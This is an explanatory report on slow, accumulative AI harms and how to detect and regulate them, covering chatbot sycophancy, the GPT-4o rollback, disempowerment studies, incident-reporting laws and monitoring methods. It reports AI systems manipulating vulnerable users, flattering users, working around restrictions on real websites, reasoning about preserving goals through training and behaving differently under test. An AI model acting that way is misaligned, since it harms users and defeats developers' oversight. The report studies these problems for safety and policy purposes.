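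*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks, in which an abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, from *accumulative* risks, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. In the paper's imagined 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and job losses have left institutions fragile. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash and wars spread. Investigators would presumably blame the cyberattack, although a healthier society might have survived it.

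She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. But the pandemic also counts against her reply, because most economies recovered within a few years. The theory is also hard to test because it has no threshold for how much damage would be too much.

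All three theories are about the future, and nobody can test them as a whole. But chatbots already show Christiano's basic mechanism, in which a system learns to satisfy a measure instead of the goal behind it.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Part of the signal usually comes from people's preferences, and people like being agreed with, so a model trained this way can become sycophantic at the expense of accuracy or users' interests.

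A slight preference is enough. Suppose that people who compare a flattering answer with an equally good frank one choose the flattering one 55% of the time, and that the untrained model flatters in half its answers. In a standard mathematical model of this training, the odds of flattery afterwards are

new odds = old odds × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)ᵏ

where k measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards rewarded answers. If k is 10, the odds go from 1 to about 7.4, and the model flatters in 88% of its answers. The people who made the choices might not realise that they had any preference for flattery. Real training combines many signals, and some of them can hold flattery back.

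In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. A sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. There is much less evidence that sycophancy makes people dependent over months, as the trials of companion chatbots showed.

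In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Real users may be harder to tell apart, but if a commercial model learned to do this, the harm would fall on a small vulnerable group. At the same 2% rate, an inspector who read 50 random conversations would expect to find one bad one.

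### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

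Before the launch, OpenAI had tested the model's abilities and safety, asked its own experts to chat with it and offered it to a small number of users. The test scores generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial with users was unlikely to catch the sycophancy, since it relied heavily on users' approval, and training on approval had helped to cause it.

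Users noticed almost at once. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising nearly any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. One person shared a reply that congratulated them on giving up their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. In its first public statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

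No law or regulator forced this reversal. It was quick because the change was sudden and large, and users remembered how ChatGPT had talked to them the week before. If OpenAI had reached the same level of flattery through small updates over two years, users would have had nothing to compare it with.

The rollback also doesn't prove that the earlier version was harmless. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so the replies his parents complain about came from versions that had caused much less public alarm.

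### Disempowerment in real conversations

The best evidence on slow failure in ordinary use comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values.

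| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that someone had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | About 0.3% |

At the rate in the first row, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Claude was more likely to agree too firmly with what a user already suspected than to invent falsehoods, which it seldom did. For example, it wrote "CONFIRMED" when a user described a conspiracy against them. Other users asked for complete romantic messages and sent them word for word. "It wasn't me" was one theme in the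 comments of those who regretted it.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when people had acted on Claude's advice or judgement against their own values, and many of those people had expressed regret. Users seem to rate harmful conversations highly unless they recognise the harm, so a company that trained on these ratings alone would reduce the harm users notice but increase the harm they miss.

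Anthropic does not train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, which the company had built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude answer each one 32 times. Selecting the answers the preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. This is better than one would expect from the ratings, but it means that the preference model wasn't correcting the problem either.

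The figures are rough. They measure potential for harm, so they may include someone who asked for help with a break-up message and was happy with the result. They may also miss actual harm, because a person who is still deluded has no reason to come back and say so. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a classifier that called every conversation "mild" would have been off by more than one level only on the severe ones. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed, different people began giving ratings, or users became more willing to confide.

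### When nobody is watching

On 18 July 2026 a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the company informed the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably took up little of their time.

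Anthropic published a report on this and similar cases two days later. During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company described the effects as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These actions were quick, and each could have left a record, but they went unnoticed for a time because nobody was checking those records closely enough.

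Other behaviour may be hard to judge even when researchers see it. Apollo Research, a safety lab, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasons without prompting about how its actions in training will shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them. Such a model might behave well in training so that developers would leave its goals alone, and they could learn very little about those goals from its good behaviour.

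Researchers can look for such reasoning in the text that many models write before they answer, but they can't always interpret it. OpenAI found that late in training, some of its models reasoned in such complicated ways about how they might be tested or rewarded that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a test. A model can also misjudge what its testers want. It may recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but still conclude that obeying them earns the reward.

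### What counts as a reportable incident

Three laws require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the authorities. To see what they would do about a slow failure, suppose that an assistant trained on approval is slightly too ready to agree with people who dislike their blood pressure tablets. Each reply acknowledges the side effects, mentions that many people stop and suggests telling a doctor. Five million patients use the assistant over two years. One in 500 stops taking the tablets because of it, and one in 100 of those dies of a stroke that the tablets would have prevented:

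people who stop: 5,000,000 ÷ 500 = 10,000

deaths: 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100

Strokes are common among such patients, so nobody can tell which 100 deaths are the extra ones.

The EU's AI Act has the broadest definition. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. There is no minimum number of victims, and a diffuse harm such as discrimination can qualify. Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents, but a general assistant is not on the high-risk list, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. A separate reporting duty already applies to the most capable general-purpose models. In principle, each of the 100 deaths would count as a serious incident. But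 the developer would have to know that its assistant had contributed to a particular stroke, and the background rate of strokes hides that connection, so the deaths would go unreported even though the definition covers them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
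- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The 100 deaths exceed the threshold of 50, but they come from thousands of separate conversations in which the assistant did roughly what people asked, so they would not be reportable under this heading even with perfect evidence of causation. A model that favours approval over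 health is arguably out of its developer's control, but that reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, so the same parts of those definitions exclude the slow failure. The version they passed in 2025 was broader in one respect, because it would have covered a model that acted without a user's request if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

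| Law | Deadline for a report | Where the slow failure drops out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Without undue delay | Nobody can link a particular death to the assistant |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | The deaths don't come from a single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Same as California |

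Whether a failure gets reported depends as much on whether the developer discovers it as on how the rules define a reportable incident. A developer that rarely checks its records will find fewer failures to report.

### Rules that reach hidden behaviour

The fourth item on California's list is unusual because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the developer must report it, even if staff catch the deception immediately.

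The rule has gaps, however. It covers only deception of the developer, so it would miss a model that misled only its users. It also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, which is sensible, since companies would otherwise have a reason to avoid such tests. The developer also has to detect the deception before it can report it, and judge whether the model was deceiving anyone or was merely confused about its situation. OpenAI struggled to work out what its models believed, which suggests that the answer will often be a matter of opinion.

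Neither of the October 2026 cases would clearly qualify. The Philadelphia tip misled the police rather than Anthropic, and it did not suggest a greater risk of mass deaths. GLM-5.3 reasoned about training in text that researchers could read, apparently to support what it took to be its developers' wishes. Anyone, including an outside lab like Apollo, may report an incident to California's emergency services office, but only developers have to.

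Other provisions don't depend on an incident. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks to public health and to society as a whole, which could include bad advice about tablets. Its voluntary code of practice also tells companies to consider whether a model tends to deceive people or departs from human intentions. But the code names four risks they must always examine (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), and a company could reasonably focus mostly on those.

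The chatbot laws that followed the teenagers' deaths come closest to regulating sycophancy itself, but they limit flattery only for children, and nearly all the blood pressure patients are adults.

### What developers can see

AI developers should be able to detect some slow failures much sooner than drug companies, schools or insurers could. A company that runs a chatbot can log every word of its conversations, whereas Merck did not watch patients take Vioxx and Wisconsin did not record how schools used its dropout scores. The chatbot company can also test a change on randomly chosen users and withdraw it from everyone within a day or so.

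These records are also large enough to reveal tiny changes. With two samples the size of Anthropic's, the smallest reliably detectable rise in the 0.076% rate is about

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.00076 ÷ 1,500,000) ≈ 0.00009

or 0.009 percentage points. Anthropic could therefore notice if severe risks went from 0.076% to about 0.085% of conversations, as long as the classifier made the same errors both times. No clinical trial could detect so small a change.

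But chat logs don't show what happens to people afterwards. The assistant's developer could count how often it agreed with someone who wanted to stop taking their tablets, but it would need medical records to find the strokes. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time, so they could not follow anyone across weeks of use. Anthropic also deletes ordinary conversations after a limited period, so the researchers had to study the trend in rated conversations. Keeping all conversations for longer would make slow harms easier to find, but it would seriously reduce privacy. And when people run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, the developer has no logs.

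Commercial incentives to curb flattery are mixed. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because a chatbot that praises everything is embarrassing and less useful. Milder flattery might embarrass nobody and bring users back more often, in which case the company would have to act against its own ratings to remove it.

An AI system could in one respect be harder to monitor than anything in those earlier cases, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. Vioxx had the same effect on the heart whether or not anyone was running a trial. The developer of such a model could collect many reassuring test results and still be wrong about what it does elsewhere.

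## Ways to find harm without waiting for a dramatic event

Drug regulators, aviation authorities and inspectors have spent decades looking for harms before they become scandals. Several of their methods would work on AI, but companies and governments have tried only some of them, and no single method finds every kind of harm.

### Reports of things going wrong

An adverse-event reporting system collects standard forms from people who think a product has hurt someone. Analysts look for outcomes that turn up unusually often with one product. The United States has required drug companies to send in such reports since 1962, and doctors and patients can add their own. NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator, so a pilot can describe a near miss without giving their name to the agency that could suspend their licence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025)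 offers this arrangement as a model.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compared 11 American reporting systems and proposed one for AI. Developers would have to report a short list of severe incidents, anyone else could report lesser ones, and those who reported promptly and honestly would have some protection from penalties. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a similar proposal for Europe that would also have an independent body investigate incidents, as in aviation. The EU and California already require some reports from developers, but nobody has tried the full scheme on AI.

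The closest thing to a test comes from medical devices that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 823 such devices and the 943 reports that the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, received about them up to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. None gave the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional. Two were filed as deaths, though in both cases the family had said the device was not to blame. None of the form's three categories (malfunction, injury and death) suits a program that slowly becomes less accurate as its patients change, or that works worse for one racial group.

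*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for only 5.2% of AI devices, a lower rate than for other devices. The AI devices may be safer, or doctors may be less likely to notice when those devices fail.

Reporting works best for unusual outcomes, such as the birth defects thalidomide caused, but badly for common ones, such as the heart attacks Vioxx caused. Gailmard and colleagues accept that regulators can't tell from reports how large a risk is unless they also know how many people use the product. They also admit that starting with a short list of severe incidents could draw scarce resources towards more speculative harms.

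Two changes would help with smaller harms. One is to collect near misses, as mature high-risk industries routinely do. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for doing this with AI. The other is to add up small incidents that share a cause, though this only helps if somebody has noticed them. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to add up related computer failures, whereas AI incident laws assess each event separately, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

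Researchers can also look for complaints that nobody has sent to a regulator. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes a program that sorts large numbers of social media posts about AI by type of harm. It detected surges of grief among users of AI companions after companies changed their products. This method is quick and cheap, but it can't find harms that people haven't recognised, and care-home residents are unlikely to post about theirs.

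### Searching linked records

Reports can also raise false alarms. In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking GLP-1 drugs, which include the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Some people who start a weight-loss drug would have had such thoughts anyway, so the reports could not show whether the drugs were responsible.

The FDA turned to Sentinel, a network of medical records that the agency built after Congress ordered it in 2007 to monitor drugs actively. The FDA used the network to compare 1,161,983 people with type 2 diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1,081,155 who had started a different diabetes drug. Because both groups had diabetes and were starting a new treatment for it, they were more alike than users and non-users would have been. The GLP-1 group had no higher risk of deliberate self-harm. A pooled analysis of 91 trials with 107,910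 patients also found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from three weight-loss drugs.

Sentinel mainly uses insurance claims, which show what drugs people collected and what doctors treated them for. Insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format, run the FDA's analysis on them and send back the results. These records currently receive new data on about 139 million people, according to Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*.

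The FDA can repeat an analysis as new records arrive, until the results suggest either a danger or no need for further action. It can also search for side effects that nobody has suspected. By the end of 2024 these searches had produced two statistically significant alerts, and the FDA decided that neither needed a full evaluation (Sentinel Operations Center, *An Assessment of the Sentinel System*, 2025).

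Sentinel often lacks the necessary data. Between 2016 and 2021, the FDA judged its standard analysis system insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns, according to slides from the Sentinel System (2024). The claims often left out test results or covered patients for too short a time to detect cancers, and they don't record medicines that people buy without a prescription.

As with those medicines, no insurer knows who uses chatbots. A Sentinel for chatbots would need companies to match their users to medical records, with consent and without revealing names, and no regulator appears to have tried this. The closest attempt so far may be a Danish study, in which Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the notes of about 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found a few dozen patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made them worse. That count is a minimum, since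 psychiatrists rarely asked about chatbots at the time, and the study can't show whether those patients would have become worse anyway.

The method suits algorithms inside institutions much better, because the institution knows whose case the algorithm handled. Medicare could require insurers to record each forecast of how long a patient will need care, then check whether patients with short forecasts died or returned to hospital more often than similar patients with longer ones.

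### Long trials and staggered rollouts

A randomised trial can detect a small effect if it has enough participants. Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025 on an experiment in which nearly 20,000 Facebook users agreed to leave the site before the 2020 American election, some for six weeks and the rest for one. Those who left for six weeks felt better than the others by 0.06 standard deviations. The four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues was too small to reliably detect an effect below about 0.22 standard deviations. Most chatbot trials have been far smaller than the Facebook experiment.

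If a company staggers a launch it already planned, researchers can also look for harm by comparing the places or users that get the product first with those still waiting. Facebook spread from college to college between 2004 and 2006, and Luca Braghieri and colleagues matched the dates to surveys of students' health. They found that mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. They published this in 2022, when those students were approaching forty. A company that randomized the order of release and surveyed users during the rollout could have had an answer within a year or two.

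Economists have used this method on AI, but to measure benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-service agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, and found that the assistant raised their productivity by about 15%. The same design could have measured whether using the assistant made agents worse at doing the job without it.

Both methods require someone to choose an outcome beforehand, and neither can detect a harm that takes ten years to appear. Companies also replace their models so often that the results of a two-year trial may apply to a product that is no longer sold. Outsiders usually depend on the company to run the experiment and to publish results that may reflect badly on it.

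### Analysing chat logs without reading them

Developers can study how people use a chatbot without staff reading the conversations. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, uses a language model to summarise each conversation and leave out personal details. It then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few people and shows analysts only descriptions of the rest. In 2025 Anthropic used Clio to estimate that about 2.9% of conversations with Claude were for emotional support, advice or company.

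Automated analysis of conversations can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to look for. But leaving small groups out of the results to protect privacy also hides rare problems, and those groups may consist of the few users in most danger. Another weakness is that conversations alone may not show how users feel. In 2025, OpenAI and MIT addressed this by adding a survey of about 4,000 users, which let them connect what people wrote to how they said they felt, although it couldn't show which caused the other.

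Outside researchers mostly have to take developers' word for such results. Since October 2025, EU law has let approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, but the law was not written for chatbots. California dropped a plan for research access from Adam's Law. Sentinel suggests a compromise in which researchers submit their analysis, and the company runs it on its own computers and releases only totals. An independent auditor would still have to check that the company ran the analysis on all the data.

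### Checking the cases of people who never complained

If few people appeal, an inspector can draw a random sample of decisions and have an expert make each one again. This needs only the original files, and it produces an error rate for everyone, including those who never complained. The US health department's inspector general did this with Medicare Advantage. Its 2022 finding that 13% of refusals met Medicare's own criteria came from a sample of 250 refusals from a single week in 2019. The margin of error is roughly

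1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.04

so the true rate was probably between 9% and 17%. That is precise enough to justify action, and much better evidence than the appeals of patients who had the strength to fight.

Michigan shows what can happen without such checks. From 2013 to 2015, a computer system there accused tens of thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud. The state later rechecked 22,427 of the cases that the system had decided by itself and found no fraud in 93% of them. It carried out this review only after lawsuits and press coverage, but checking a sample of 50 cases in the first month would have revealed the problem.

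Audits of this kind work for refusals, accusations and grades, where an expert can say what the right answer was. They can't find learning loss or loneliness, which involve no decision to check. They also miss people who were discouraged from applying.

### Simulated users

A developer can test for slow changes by having one AI system play a user and talk to another. The tester writes a character, such as a widow who is losing touch with her friends, and runs the conversation many times. A person or program then scores how the assistant behaves as the conversation goes on. In 2025 Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusions deepened over 12 messages. In about 40% of the 128 runs, the model never suggested getting help, though newer models may well do better.

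Twelve messages are still far fewer than a person might send in a year of use. Li and colleagues argue that safety tests should follow interactions across sessions, and point out that an assessor who scores only the last answer learns little even from a long conversation. A tester could simulate the widow and run 100 sessions overnight, once with the assistant's memory on and once with it off, and count how often the assistant encourages her to ring a friend. Researchers have proposed more of these tests than they have run.

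Simulation is fast and puts nobody at risk, so it is a good way to reject a bad design before launch. But it measures only what the assistant does. Whether that behaviour hurts real people, for example by making a widow lonelier, has to be studied separately. A model may also behave better if it detects that it is being tested.

### Making officials look at the figures

Better data won't help if officials ignore them. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to protect each branch of the American government from sudden public alarm. They proposed a congressional committee to rank risks, publicise misplaced spending and suggest corrections. The White House office that reviews regulations would gain power to set priorities, and independent scientists would quickly check frightening claims. A public website would list the likelihood of different dangers and explain where experts disagree. Judges could strike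 down rules that plainly did more harm than good.

These changes were meant to address neglected dangers as well as exaggerated ones. The White House office already weighs the costs and benefits of major regulations, but Congress never created the proposed committee, and no country has tried the whole package on AI. It would probably work badly at first, because officials who must justify a rule with numbers will favour harms that somebody has already counted, and few diffuse AI harms have been counted. Insulating officials from the public without improving monitoring could make the neglect worse.

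Kuran and Sunstein also defended laws that let producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products. They conceded that the threat of a lawsuit might silence people with genuine warnings. This objection seems decisive for AI, where a bereaved parent would face one of the richest companies in the world.

A cheaper and less drastic option is to publish a list of risks. In July 2025 the British government published its first *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which describes 26 slow-moving threats to the country, including some from AI. It does not rank them by size, so it can't show whether spending on each threat matches its size. A ranking would be more useful, though its compilers would have to remember to include harms such as loneliness.

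Legislators can also schedule reviews in advance, so that a law is reconsidered even without a scandal. The AI Act requires the European Commission to check every year whether the Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing. Gailmard and colleagues also suggest sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless legislators renew it. This looks risky for laws on diffuse harm, because companies will remember the expiry date after the people the law protects have forgotten it. A compulsory review is safer because the law stays in force.

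### Someone to complain on their behalf

Each American state has a long-term care ombudsman, whose staff and volunteers visit care homes and take up residents' problems. These visitors can talk to residents who would never file a complaint, and could ask them about monitoring cameras or robot companions. Children need a similar advocate. In the 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, no child gives their own account; a journalist, litigant, regulator or company always speaks for them.

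Advocates may be drawn to dramatic harms too. In April 2025, England's Children's Commissioner made the office's best-known demand on AI, a ban on apps that create fake nude images. The ban may well deserve priority, but an advocate who depends on publicity has the same reasons as any campaigner to choose vivid cases.

Britain has a better remedy for diffuse harm, the "super-complaint". Certain consumer groups can file one on behalf of everyone affected, and the regulator must respond within 90 days. In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice used one to argue that companies were overcharging loyal customers by about £4 billion a year, with older people among those most at risk. Since January 2022, insurers have had to offer existing home and motor customers prices no higher than a new customer would pay, though no single victim had become famous. Since the end of 2025, approved groups have also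 been able to make super-complaints about online safety, which could cover some chatbots.

### The democratic objection

Many people object to insulating officials because the public is entitled to decide which risks it minds most. Siddiqui's *Availability cascades* gives the example of sharks. If most people agree that death by shark is worse than death by car, a government that spends more per death to prevent shark attacks is doing what its citizens want. Insulated experts might also listen too closely to the companies they regulate, because those companies will keep attending meetings after the public stops.

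Kuran and Sunstein reply that people may legitimately find one risk less acceptable than another of the same size, if they judge by the best available facts. Their committee was meant to take such values into account. A government that responds only to outcry will also tend to neglect children and people with dementia, who can put little pressure on it themselves.

Neither point gives experts a right to overrule a legislature. A sensible compromise would let a monitoring body force a neglected harm onto the agenda, with a deadline for a public answer, but not remove a harm that the public cares about. Super-complaints already work this way. The compromise gives up part of what Kuran and Sunstein wanted, because legislators could still overreact to a small danger, but it deals with neglect without weakening democracy much.

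### A worked design: dependence among older users

Suppose a company with 10 million users aged 70 or over plans to let its assistant remember their past conversations and start new ones. Some users would enjoy the companionship, and others might come to depend on it. The design below combines a staggered rollout with repeated checks of the kind Sentinel makes. Nobody appears to have run a trial like it.

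To create a comparison group, the company invites older users to volunteer and gives a randomly chosen half of them the new features now. The others keep the current version for a year. Because everyone already uses the assistant, the comparison tests the new features, not the assistant as a whole.

*Outcome.* An independent research organisation phones the volunteers at the start, after six months and after a year. It counts someone as dependent if at least two of these are true: they have tried and failed to use the assistant less, they become distressed without it, they see less of other people because of it, or they no longer make everyday decisions alone. It ignores hours of use, since a housebound person may talk to an assistant all day and be better off. The callers also question a friend or relative, who may notice signs the user misses.

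*Sample size.* Nobody has a reliable figure for dependence among older users, so assume that 3% would be dependent after a year without the new features. To detect a rise to 4%, using the same formula as for the depression app, each group needs

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 5,300

If a quarter of the volunteers drop out, the company must recruit about 7,100 for each group. The first round of calls would show whether 3% is realistic. If the true figure were 10%, detecting a one-point rise would take nearly 15,000 people in each group. Among 10 million users, a one-point rise means 100,000 more dependent people.

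The trial lasts a year. It stops at six months only if the gap between the groups exceeds about 1.1 points, or three standard errors. With a threshold that high, the six-month check adds very little to the risk of a false alarm.

*Trigger.* The company and the regulator agree before the trial that a one-point rise is the most they will accept. They also publish what each result will lead to:

| Extra dependence after a year | Response |
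|---|---|
| 0.7 points or more | Stop offering the features to new users over 70 and phase them out for existing ones |
| 0.3 to 0.7 points | Extend the trial for another year |
| Less than 0.3 points | Release the features and survey a fresh sample each year |

The margin of error is about 0.7 points either way, so a result of 0.7 or more is unlikely to be chance. If the result is below 0.3, a true rise of more than one point is unlikely. The trial would trigger the features' withdrawal about four times in five if they caused a one-point rise. If they were harmless, it would wrongly trigger withdrawal about one time in forty and delay their release somewhat more often.

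The people most at risk are the hardest to include in the trial. Someone with dementia may be unable to consent or answer questions by telephone. Even if 1,000 people with memory problems completed the trial in each group, it could reliably detect an increase among them only if the rate rose from 3% to about 5.6% or more. The regulator would need to pay for a larger sample of these users, recruited with help from relatives or ombudsmen, before it allowed the company to offer them the features.
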